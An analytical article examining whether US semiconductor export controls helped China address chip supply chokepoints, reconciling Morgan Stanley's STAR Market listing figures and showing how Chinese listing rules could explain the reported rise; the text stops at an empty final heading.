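# Did US export controls help China fix its chip supply chokepoints? The September 2026 report and the wider evidence

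## Export controls, chokepoints and Shanghai's STAR Market

*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, a September 2026 article on the technology site TechRadar, reported that American sales bans had given Chinese companies a reason to develop their own versions of foreign chip technology. As evidence, it cited a South China Morning Post report on the investment bank Morgan Stanley's count of companies newly listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology firms.

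A chokepoint here means a step in a supply chain that a few foreign suppliers dominate, so that losing them would stop production. Companies working on such steps made up about one in five of the STAR Market's new listings in 2026, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. These figures reflect how many firms are trying to replace the foreign suppliers, but they don't show whether any has succeeded. They also don't show how much US policy contributed, because China had set out to build its own chip industry years before the main controls came in.

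### How a US export control works

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or countries, or allows it only under licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and issues licences, which the National Law Review describes as official authorisations to export items that cannot otherwise be exported freely. Most US exports to China in 2020 did not need a licence. Of the $124.6 billion of goods exported that year, an estimated $22.6 billion involved technology on the list and only $478 million needed a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

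The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security began the list in 1997 to keep goods away from weapons programmes, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The bureau most often reviews licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. Some entries cover every item under US jurisdiction and others only a few. Under the November 2025 version of the FAQs, a listing did not by itself bind a company's legally separate subsidiaries.

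A listing therefore falls short of an embargo. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the bureau reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed companies, the telecoms and electronics group Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, according to the research service's later report on semiconductors, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Anyone who credits the controls with an effect has to consider what they stopped in practice, which is less than the rules' text suggests.

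The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made abroad. Without it, a buyer could avoid the controls by ordering the same chip from a factory in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over a foreign item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* says the Huawei version applies only if the seller knows that Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes or buys. If Huawei designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory knowingly makes it for Huawei on American machines of the specified kind, the factory needs Washington's permission to deliver it, even though neither company is American and the chip never passes through the United States.

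### The controls from 2018 to 2025

The Congressional Research Service dates the tightening of semiconductor controls on China to 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the list, effective 16 May 2019. Huawei's suppliers then needed a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei from 15 May 2020. The bureau's guidance, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), gives 17 August 2020 as the effective date of a revised version.

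On 7 October 2022 the bureau turned from named companies to China as a whole. The rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted sales of powerful computing chips and, separately, of the equipment for making advanced chips in China. The thresholds for a factory depend on what it makes:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with three-dimensional transistors (the nanometre figure labels a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller means more advanced);
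- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above those thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge applications for multinationals' factories case by case. The equipment rules took effect immediately, the limits on Americans helping such factories on 12 October, and the chip rules on 21 October. Factories making older generations of chips could keep buying much of their foreign equipment.

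Nvidia, the American company whose processors train most large AI models, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China with a slower link between processors. The bureau restricted both on 17 October 2023. The new rules, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped link speed as a test and added a limit on "performance density", roughly computing power relative to chip size. The bureau also controlled more types of manufacturing equipment and listed two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, with their subsidiaries. Nvidia then brought out the H20, a less powerful chip that fell below the new limits. Chinese firms could therefore lawfully buy capable American AI processors, though not the best ones, for most of the period from late 2022 to early 2025.

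The package of 2 December 2024 went further in restricting China's own chip production. It covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau gave two objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI for war, and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". If TechRadar's interpretation is correct, the controls have worked against the second objective.

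US policy went back and forth in 2025. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence, and Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. In August the bureau approved sales of the H20 and of a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The bureau also imposed licence requirements on chip-design software in May, then withdrew them in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. Chinese buyers also came under pressure from their own government to choose Chinese chips. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington had approved it, and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service.

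In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment. The administration put the arrangement into effect the next month. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the arrangement.

### The steps of chipmaking and who supplied them

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. Making one takes over 1,000 steps and around 300 materials, and large producers rely on as many as 16,000 suppliers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Global semiconductor market shares* (2022).

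Chipmaking begins with design, when engineers lay out the circuits in electronic design automation (EDA) software. The EDA market was tiny, at $8.27 billion in 2021. Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Mentor Graphics, a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens, reportedly held 70% of it. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only American firms offered the full range of functions for designing cutting-edge chips.

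A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and treats it with gases and chemicals such as photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Japanese companies led in both wafers and photoresist, and Shin-Etsu and SUMCO were the largest wafer makers. Across all materials, though, Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) put Japan's share at only 12%, below South Korea's 18%.

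Lithography then uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan control the market for lithography machines; the Chinese maker SMEE has reached a share of just 4% in one class of machine for older chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China, which in principle should keep Chinese factories from producing two- and three-nanometre chips, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

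Between rounds of lithography, deposition machines lay down films a few atoms thick and etching machines cut the printed pattern into them. These steps repeat until the circuit is complete. According to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply*, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan led in deposition and etching machines in 2022 and still do. Across all types of chipmaking equipment, Evertiq puts the United States' share at 47%, Japan's at 26% and the European Union's at 18%. The US share was too small to shut China out, so Washington negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own.

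Few companies have the skill to run these machines at the smallest dimensions. According to MacroPolo, only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea could produce chips at five nanometres and below at scale. MacroPolo also identifies Samsung, SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States as the only makers of HBM.

Packaging is the last step, in which a specialist firm cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and encloses them, or joins several into one unit. China was strongest at this step, where its company JCET ranked beside Taiwan's ASE and the United States' Amkor. Estimates of national shares vary widely, with MacroPolo giving the United States 20% and Evertiq 3%. This is probably because Evertiq counts capacity by plant location, and Amkor does most of its work in Asia. Many statements about who "dominates" a step are ambiguous in the same way.

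### Stranglehold technologies

The Chinese expression behind "chokepoint" is *ka bozi* (卡脖子), literally "to grip someone by the neck", often translated as "stranglehold". It entered the policy vocabulary in 2018. In April of that year the US Commerce Department cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, and ZTE soon halted its main operations. Within days *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, began a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could withhold. The series started with lithography machines, then chips, but also covered technologies well beyond semiconductors, including heavy gas turbines, the main bearings of tunnelling machines and scanning electron microscopes. In May 2018 Xi Jinping told an assembly of Chinese scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by asking, buying or begging. In December 2020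 the Communist Party's annual economic conference called for solving a batch of stranglehold problems soon.

American officials saw the same dependence as a source of leverage. According to Dallas (2024), their central assumption was that US dominance in select specialised areas creates chokepoints that Washington can use as weapons. They measured chokepoints by market share. The European Parliamentary Research Service also uses market share, and counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market.

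Market share is a poor guide to how hard a chokepoint is to remove. Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers around a factory, yet the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* classes them as relatively simple, and China already makes some. EUV machines are harder to make, and only ASML has brought one to market. A Chinese start-up in either field could fairly say it was working on a stranglehold technology, and a count of companies would weigh both equally.

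### China's chip policy before the controls

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before it had reason to fear losing access to the American one. In 2014 it issued a national semiconductor policy aimed at building a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. The same year it set up a national chip investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round. The 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

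China's drive for chip independence at first led it to buy more from abroad, because new factories need equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. The service judges that before 2018, American sales earned revenue for US firms and also allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities.

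This complicates the claim that the controls "helped". The number of Chinese chip firms would have grown somewhat after 2022 even without US action, because the money and the targets were already in place. A rise since 2022 does not show that the controls helped, because the growth that would have happened without them cannot be observed. The United States also tightened its controls partly because of China's efforts to build a semiconductor industry under Made in China 2025, as CSET observes, so the two policies would have grown together to some extent even if neither affected the other's success.

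### The STAR Market

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The company never has to repay the money it raises from new shares, which suits a chip business that may spend years on research and machinery before it earns anything. A listing also gives founders and early backers a way to sell their stakes, which makes investors more willing to fund young firms.

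The STAR Market opened in Shanghai in 2019 as China's answer to Nasdaq. Its registration system was meant to make listing easier for high-tech firms (Euronews, 2025). SMIC raised $6.62 billion there in July 2020, and its shares rose 246% on the first day, according to RANE's *A Year On, China's Tech-Focused Stock Market Is Making Strides* (2020). SMIC received only the offer price, so the first-day gain went to investors who had bought the new shares. SMIC was by then twenty years old and already traded in Hong Kong, so a STAR Market debut does not necessarily mean that a new company has appeared.

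Moore Threads fits TechRadar's account more closely. A former Nvidia executive founded it in 2020 to design graphics processors. The US government put it on the Entity List in October 2023, and in December 2025 it went public on the STAR Market in one of the largest offerings since the market opened. Investors were enthusiastic even though Euronews describes it as a second-tier chipmaker whose products are less advanced and less widely used than those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, or Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon. Huawei is at the centre of China's effort to replace American chips, but it does not appear in any count of new listings because it has never sold shares to the public.

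## What the September 2026 report counted

TechRadar took the figures it published on 3 September 2026 from the South China Morning Post's account of Morgan Stanley's count. Taken literally, the figures contradict each other. The most likely ways of reconciling them imply that fewer chokepoint companies now go public each year than in 2022, even though their share of new listings has doubled.

### Morgan Stanley's figures as TechRadar gives them

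The bank's sample was 229 STAR Market IPOs "between 2022 and 2026". It classified a company as a chokepoint company if it works in an area where China depends on foreign technology. Such companies made up fewer than one in ten listings in 2022 and about one in five in 2026. TechRadar reports that there were 21 in 2026, 19 of them connected to chips.

TechRadar also reports that companies adding to China's self-sufficiency rose from 41% of listings in 2022 to about 60% in 2026. This looks like a wider category that includes the chokepoint companies. If so, the chokepoint companies account for more than half of the 19-point rise.

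The 19 chip companies make this count narrower than the word "chokepoint" suggests. Morgan Stanley's figures on substitution apply almost entirely to semiconductors, while China's list of stranglehold technologies extends well beyond them. The STAR Market is also fairly mixed. Of its 611 companies in July 2026, 274 were in information technology, 144 in industry and 120 in healthcare.

### New listings by year

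The 21 companies can't be about a fifth of the STAR Market's 2026 listings, because that would mean about 105 IPOs, and the board had far fewer. Huang (2026), *七载淬炼 科创板锻造中国硬科技核心增长极*, a China Securities Journal feature on the board's seventh anniversary, counted 611 companies on the board on 21 July 2026. Data from the financial information firm Wind, printed with the feature, show that only 12 of them had listed since January. For earlier years, PwC's *2022年度中国首次公开招股洞察* (2023), an annual review of Chinese IPOs, gives the number of offerings and the money they raised.

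| Period | STAR Market IPOs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, from July | 70 | $11.8 billion |
| 2020 | 145 | $32.3 billion |
| 2021 | 162 | $32.5 billion |
| 2022 | 123 | $36.6 billion |
| 2023 to 2025 | about 99 | – |
| 2026, to 21 July | 12 | 20.6 billion yuan (about $3 billion) |

The figure for 2023 to 2025 is 611 minus the other rows. It is approximate because a company that has left the board had an IPO but is not included in the 611.

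There were 12 new listings in under seven months of 2026, up from 8 in the same period of 2025, and they raised two and a half times as much money. This counted as a recovery because listings had fallen so far by 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reported in June that technology listings in mainland China were heading for their strongest year since 2023. The STAR Market was still far below its level in 2022, the year Morgan Stanley uses as a comparison for 2026.

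The 21 chokepoint companies cannot all have listed between January and 21 July, because the board gained only 12 companies of any kind in that period. Deloitte's *Chinese mainland IPOs to continue to grow further with iconic listings* (2026) reports 19 IPOs on the whole Shanghai exchange, including its main board, in the first half of the year. A few large offerings followed. The memory maker CXMT listed between late July and early September. Global Times' *Boom in hard‑tech IPOs testifies to China's chip innovation drive* (2026) reports that the AI chip designer Enflame opened its share sale on 2 September. But reaching 105 new listings by the time TechRadar published would have required 93 more in about six weeks.

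Morgan Stanley's sample of 229 is probably every STAR Market IPO from January 2022 until the bank stopped counting. The table shows about 234 IPOs from the start of 2022 to 21 July 2026. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *New Core Arena, Hard-Tech Future* (2026) mentions 608 STAR Market companies that had reported their annual results by 30 April, three fewer than the July total, so the count since the start of 2022 would have reached 229 in the first months of 2026. The problem is with the 21, or with the date attached to it.

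### What the 21 companies could be

The 21 may be the total for all the years. In that case, chokepoint companies made up 9% of the 229 listings, and the "one in five" for 2026 is a separate figure based on only two or three of that year's 12 listings. If the 2022 share was just under a tenth, about 11 chokepoint companies listed that year, which leaves seven or eight among the roughly 99 listings of 2023 to 2025. The share would have stayed between 7% and 9% for four years before two or three companies raised it to a fifth in 2026.

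The 21 may also be all the chokepoint companies that listed after 2022. Subtracting PwC's 123 IPOs for 2022 from the 229 leaves 106, and 21 is 19.8% of 106, or about one in five. Morgan Stanley would then have compared 2022 with the whole period since, and somebody would have shortened "2023 to 2026" to "2026". This explanation accounts for every chokepoint figure in TechRadar's article and requires only one mistaken date. The rise would then be real but spread over more than three years, and it would be impossible to tell when in that period it happened.

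A third explanation is that the sample combines companies that listed in 2022 with companies that applied to list in 2026. The numbers support this only weakly. Subtracting 105 from 229 leaves 124, close to the 123 listings PwC counted in 2022, but the 105 comes from dividing 21 by "about one in five". Any share between 18% and 22% would fit that phrase and leave anywhere from 112 to 134 companies for 2022. The close match is also more simply explained by the number of companies listed since 2022, which happens to be about 106.

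The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges accepted 242 IPO applications in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*, so 105 applications on the STAR Market alone would be more than two-fifths of the total. One applicant was XPHOR, a Shanghai maker of chips that process light signals, whose application was accepted at the end of June. But applications are a poor measure of listings. Yicai Global also reported that the three exchanges accepted only six more applications between July and early November, while more reviews ended without a listing, especially for chip companies. Comparing companies that listed in 2022 with companies that applied in 2026 would exaggerate the growth of whichever industry had the most applicants.

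Finally, the article may contain a copying error. For example, "about one in five" could be a rounded 21%, which a writer might have miscopied as 21 companies. Only the percentages would then be usable, and those for 2026 would again be based on about a dozen listings.

The first two explanations are the most likely because both are consistent with the 229 IPOs being a complete list since the start of 2022, as they appear to be. Choosing between them would require the bank's figures for each year.

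### A larger share of a smaller number

Under either of the likelier explanations of TechRadar's figures, fewer chokepoint companies are going public than before, though the figures could be mistaken for a large increase. About 11 listed in 2022. If the 21 are the total for all years, two or three listed in the first half of 2026 or slightly later. If the 21 listed between 2023 and 2026, the average was about six a year. Their share of listings doubled because listings by other kinds of company fell even faster.

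The self-sufficiency figures follow the same pattern. In 2022, 41% of 123 listings was about 50 companies, while 60% of the 12 listings up to 21 July 2026 would be about seven. Chinese regulators restricted IPOs in general but gave priority to companies working on chokepoints, which could raise the share even if nobody founded an additional company.

The number of chokepoint companies also rises only if the 2026 figures describe applications, in which case it goes from about 11 to 21. That would be better evidence of growing activity, but it still wouldn't show how many applicants had a working product.

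None of this means that fewer Chinese companies are working on chokepoints. A company can spend years on a foreign-dominated technology without going public, and Huawei never has. The number of IPOs in a year depends on how many companies want to list and how many regulators approve. When approvals fall sharply, IPO counts stop being a good measure of how much work is going on.

### Could the rise be chance?

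If the one-in-five figure describes 2026 alone, it is weak evidence that anything has changed, because a share calculated from a dozen or so listings can change a great deal by luck. Suppose that 20 companies had listed by early September, which is a generous assumption, and that four of them were chokepoint companies. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced this result, runs from 6% to 44%, which includes the 2022 share of about 9%. If the underlying rate were still 9%, there would be about a one in ten chance of four or more chokepoint companies among 20 listings, and about a three in ten chance of two or more among 12.

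In the larger samples, by contrast, 21 of 106 companies after 2022 were chokepoint companies, against 11 of 123 in 2022. A gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The result hardly changes if the 2022 figure was 12, the most that "fewer than one in ten" allows, or if the comparison is between 105 applicants and 124 listed companies. So if Morgan Stanley did compare 2022 with all the later years, the rise in the share is probably not due to chance.

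These calculations treat each listing as an independent draw. But a regulator who favours chip companies one year affects many listings at once, so the real uncertainty is greater. A low probability that the result arose by chance also doesn't show whether the cause was a change in who may list or a change in what Chinese companies do.

### Working on a chokepoint and resolving it

TechRadar's headline claims that the controls helped China "iron out" its chokepoints, but Morgan Stanley's category covers companies that work on them. To resolve a chokepoint, Chinese suppliers have to make a product that is good enough for their customers, in sufficient quantity, without depending on another foreign input that could be cut off. A company can join the STAR Market well before then, and many list to raise the money they need to get there. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up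 IPOs in 2026* (2026) reports that XPHOR planned to raise 2.43 billion yuan (about $358 million), partly to expand capacity. Morgan Stanley would count such a company on the day it listed, before the new capacity existed.

An example from outside the chip industry shows how many stages there can be. Jianxin Superconducting (健信超导), a STAR Market company, makes superconducting magnets for MRI scanners. Foreign companies had long dominated the market for these magnets, which normally need scarce liquid helium to keep them cold. Jianxin's chairman told Huang that the company spent about ten years and more than 10 million yuan a year developing a magnet that needs no liquid helium. It succeeded in 2019 and now produces the magnets in batches, but its share of the world market for superconducting magnets is still only 6% to 7%. Whether Jianxin has solved its problem therefore depends on whether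 the standard is invention or market share. Neither standard establishes whether Chinese scanner makers could carry on if foreign suppliers stopped selling to them, which is what matters for a chokepoint.

Moore Threads, the graphics chip designer that listed in December 2025, expected revenue of 1.65 to 1.75 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier, and it made a profit in the first quarter. Sales are better evidence of substitution than a listing, because buyers have tried the product and paid for it, but they do not prove that a chokepoint has gone. A buyer may accept a Chinese chip with worse performance because the foreign one is unavailable, and the Chinese designer may itself rely on foreign machines or memory. A count of companies cannot show whether either is true, so evidence that a particular chokepoint has been resolved has to come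 from the machines, materials and chips themselves.

### Where the causal claim comes from

The Morgan Stanley figures in TechRadar's article are all counts and percentages. The causal claims are TechRadar's own, although its headline ends with "report finds". The article says that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions and that sales bans gave them a reason to develop their own technology. It also suggests that China may no longer need American hardware.

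The incentives explanation is plausible, but the listing figures are a poor test of it. They compare 2022 with later years, but Washington had already acted against ZTE and Huawei by then, so some of the companies that listed in 2022 may have been responding to American pressure. That would make the controls' influence look smaller than it was. The delay between founding a company and listing it makes their influence look larger. Moore Threads took about five years to list, so it was already operating when the October 2022 rules came in. If that is typical, few of the chokepoint companies in the count can have been founded because of those rules, though the rules may have brought existing companies more customers and investors.

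Enflame's prospectus supports TechRadar's explanation more directly than the bank's percentages do. Enflame told investors that Nvidia's future sales in China were very uncertain and that Chinese designers would continue to gain market share. But it was trying to sell shares, and the uncertainty about Nvidia came partly from Beijing's own pressure on buyers. Investors applied for about 6,109 times as many shares as Enflame's online offering contained, but they also had a simpler reason to apply, because new shares on the STAR Market had risen by an average of 467% on their first day of trading in 2026, according to Wind's figures up to 21 July.

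The suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware goes furthest beyond the data. A fifth of new listings could be chokepoint companies even if all their customers still preferred to buy from Nvidia. Moore Threads' products give some reason for doubt. One of its systems for running AI models uses the company's own chips to process the user's request, which takes a lot of computing power. The system uses what the China Securities Journal calls "mainstream international" graphics processors to generate the answer, which depends more on how fast data can move in and out of memory.

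## How listing rules and state money shape who goes public

Chinese regulators gave chokepoint companies priority while cutting listings overall. That priority alone could explain the whole rise in Morgan Stanley's figures if it made a chokepoint company about two and a half times as likely to list as any other applicant.

### From application to listing

A company that wants to list on the STAR Market hires an investment bank as its sponsor. The company assesses in writing how well it fits the market's purpose, and the sponsor checks the assessment and adds its own opinion. The Shanghai Stock Exchange then questions the company about its filing, and a listing committee votes. If the committee approves, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) decides whether to register the offering. The company can sell its shares only once the offering is registered.

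Under the older system, the CSRC reviewed applications itself and sometimes paused IPOs when the market fell. In practice it has kept control of the pace of IPOs, although China Services Info's *New STAR rises in Shanghai* reported that companies were now expected to be able to go public whenever they met the standards and filed the documents.

The rules also favour some industries over others. The exchange's admission rule of April 2024 requires sponsors to follow national strategy and industrial policy. It opens the market to companies in a list of high-tech fields that starts with semiconductors, restricts financial technology, and bars property and finance companies. Applicants normally have to pass four tests:

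- research spending of at least 5% of revenue, or 80 million yuan in total, over three years;
- at least 10% of staff in research;
- at least seven invention patents that the company uses in its main business;
- revenue of 300 million yuan in the latest year, or average growth of 25% a year over three years.

A company that fails these tests can still qualify in one of five other ways, including by selling key equipment, components or materials that the state encourages and that have replaced imports. A chokepoint company with a working product can therefore qualify in a way that a maker of ordinary software or consumer goods cannot.

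The exchange's consultation draft of a replacement rule comes with a model form on which applicants explain whether they work in a *ka bozi*, or stranglehold, field. Companies have good reason to say they do. If Morgan Stanley's analysts relied on prospectuses to classify companies, some of the increase could reflect how companies present themselves.

An applicant also has to meet one of five financial standards, which Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements* sets out.

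| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Financial tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profits in both of the last two years, totalling 50 million yuan; or a profit in the last year and revenue of 100 million yuan |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of 200 million yuan; research spending of 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan; operating cash flow of 100 million yuan over three years |
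| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | None |

The fifth standard replaces the financial tests with conditions on the company's technology, its progress and the size of its market, and is the only one open to a company with almost no revenue. Only the first standard requires a profit, so the written rules allowed loss-making chip companies with some sales to list throughout the period. In practice, listings of unprofitable companies stopped in September 2023, according to *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

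### What regulators changed between 2023 and 2026

On 18 August 2023 the CSRC announced a package of measures to revive the stock market. According to the China Securities Journal, the package included both a "green channel" for technology companies that had made breakthroughs in key technologies and control over the pace of IPOs. Nine days later the CSRC said it would slow IPOs for the time being. Shen and Wu (2023) reported in *China companies' fundraising options narrow after IPO restrictions* that it wanted to support the price of existing shares. Fewer new shares would leave investors with more money to buy existing ones.

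New listings on mainland exchanges rose from 105 in 2018 to 524 in 2021, according to Wu Mingzhou (2023) in the newspaper *International Finance News*. After the August announcement, 42 companies sold shares, down from 105 in the same period a year earlier, according to Zhang in *China's IPO volume tumbles 70 per cent after CSRC tightens rules*. The slowdown lasted on the STAR Market and ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies. Shi's sample of IPOs on the two boards, in *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), leaves out financial firms and extreme cases. It has 948 IPOs from the 32 months before the change and 60 from the nearly 17 months after it, a fall from about 30 a month to fewer than four.

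Technology companies' proceeds from mainland listings also fell, from $15.7 billion in 2023 to $2.7 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne. The Wire China reports that more than 400 companies of all kinds withdrew their listing applications in 2024, many of them deterred by the number of questions the CSRC asked. Any priority for chokepoint companies therefore applied within a much smaller pool of applicants.

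That priority became more explicit during 2024. In May a CSRC official promised financing priority to companies that break foreign strangleholds in core technologies, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms breaking foreign strangleholds in core technologies will enjoy financing priority* (2024). In its eight measures for the STAR Market, dated 19 June 2024, the CSRC gave listing priority to "hard tech" companies that make breakthroughs in key core technologies. It also offered support to good companies that were not yet profitable and called for strict control over which companies could list.

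The STAR Market reopened to unprofitable companies in mid-2025. On 13 July the exchange created a separate segment for them, called the "growth tier", and moved 32 existing STAR Market companies into it. Regulators also revived the fifth standard, which no company had used since June 2023, and widened it to artificial intelligence, commercial spaceflight and low-altitude aviation. Until then it had mostly served drug developers, so suspending it for two years had kept some biotech companies out of the listings. That would raise the chip industry's share of listings even if no additional chip company went public.

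In June 2026 regulators opened the fifth standard to developers of large AI models. Applicants must have launched at least one model that customers use on a large scale, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The CSRC also promised support for "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. These changes came too late to explain much about the dozen companies that had listed by 21 July, but they will change the mix of companies that list after them. The model developer Zhipu AI, for example, wants to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market.

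Edward Au, a managing partner at the accounting firm Deloitte China, told The Wire China in 2025 that a company whose innovations help the country overcome chokepoints will probably get approval to list. FT中文网's *Moore Threads taps China IPO investors as it faces challenges, opportunities* describes such companies listing ahead of others that had often waited longer.

### How selection alone can double the share

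Suppose 200 companies apply to list every year, and 20 of them work on chokepoints. In the first year, regulators approve 60% of the chokepoint companies and 60% of the rest. In the second year, the same kinds of companies apply, but regulators cut approvals for all except the chokepoint companies.

| | Applicants each year | Approved in year one | Approved in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint companies | 20 | 12 | 12 |
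| Other companies | 180 | 108 | 48 |
| Chokepoint share | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The share doubles even though the same companies apply. It would also double if regulators cut approvals for both groups, to 3 chokepoint companies and 12 others. The second case is closer to what happened on the STAR Market, where the number of chokepoint listings probably fell.

If *p* is the chokepoint companies' share of applicants, *a* their approval rate and *b* everyone else's, their share of listings is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This share depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on how many companies regulators approve overall. In the example, the ratio rises from 1 to 2.25.

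The same calculation works for Morgan Stanley's count, if the count is read as comparing 2022 (about 11 of 123 listings) with all later years (21 of 106). If the mix of applicants stayed the same and regulators treated everyone equally in 2022, a ratio of about 2.5 would account for the whole rise. An advantage of that size is plausible given what officials promised and how few companies got through, but these figures cannot show that it existed.

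Chinese technology companies raised $6.6 billion in Hong Kong in 2025, compared with $3.6 billion on the mainland, according to AsiaOne. The STAR Market's figures exclude companies that gave up on Shanghai and listed in Hong Kong instead. If companies without priority were more likely to leave, their departure would also have raised the chokepoint share in Shanghai.

### Moore Threads and MetaX

MetaX and Moore Threads both design graphics processors, and the exchange accepted both companies' applications on 30 June 2025. The committee approved Moore Threads after 88 days, the shortest wait of any STAR Market applicant it had approved that year, according to the newspaper article *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025). The CSRC registered Moore Threads' offering on 30 October, 122 days after the application. MetaX waited 135 days for registration, according to the dates in its report on how it has used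 its IPO money, *2026年半年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026).

Moore Threads was losing money when it applied to go public, with losses of 5.9 billion yuan from the start of 2022 to September 2025, according to TrendForce. It spent 3.8 billion yuan on research from 2022 to 2024, more than six times its revenue for those years. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Circuit Maker Moore Threads Greenlit for Shanghai IPO* (2025) reports that the IPO raised about 8 billion yuan, which the company planned to spend on its next AI and graphics chips and on working capital. Moore Threads made a profit of 29 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, but would have lost 54 million without one-off items, according to its quarterly report.

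State-linked investors backed Moore Threads before it listed. By November 2024 the company had raised more than 5 billion yuan in six private rounds, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024). The investors included Shenzhen Capital Group and an investment arm of China Mobile, as well as the private technology companies Tencent and ByteDance. The listing raised more than the six rounds combined.

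MetaX raised 4.2 billion yuan, or 3.9 billion after costs, and its shares began trading on 17 December 2025. Its annual report for 2025 gives a net loss of 789 million yuan on revenue of 1.64 billion, with research spending equal to 62% of revenue. Revenue had more than doubled, which implies about 743 million yuan in 2024. Moore Threads had revenue of 438 million yuan that year. Both companies were well above the 300 million yuan in the fourth standard, so they had enough revenue to list without the fifth, but they needed regulators to start admitting unprofitable companies again.

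US restrictions hurt both companies' supply chains. After Moore Threads was put on the Entity List, TSMC could no longer make its chips. The company had to look for new suppliers, which could raise its costs and slow its research, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that both companies stressed that they were using Chinese replacements. US policy made it harder for Moore Threads to produce chips, even if it also made the company more attractive to regulators and investors.

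Approval did not mean the state had confirmed that the chips worked. Moore Threads' prospectus and MetaX's draft prospectus both carry the standard warning that decisions by the CSRC and the exchange do not guarantee the accuracy of the filing or the value of the investment.

### What the money can do

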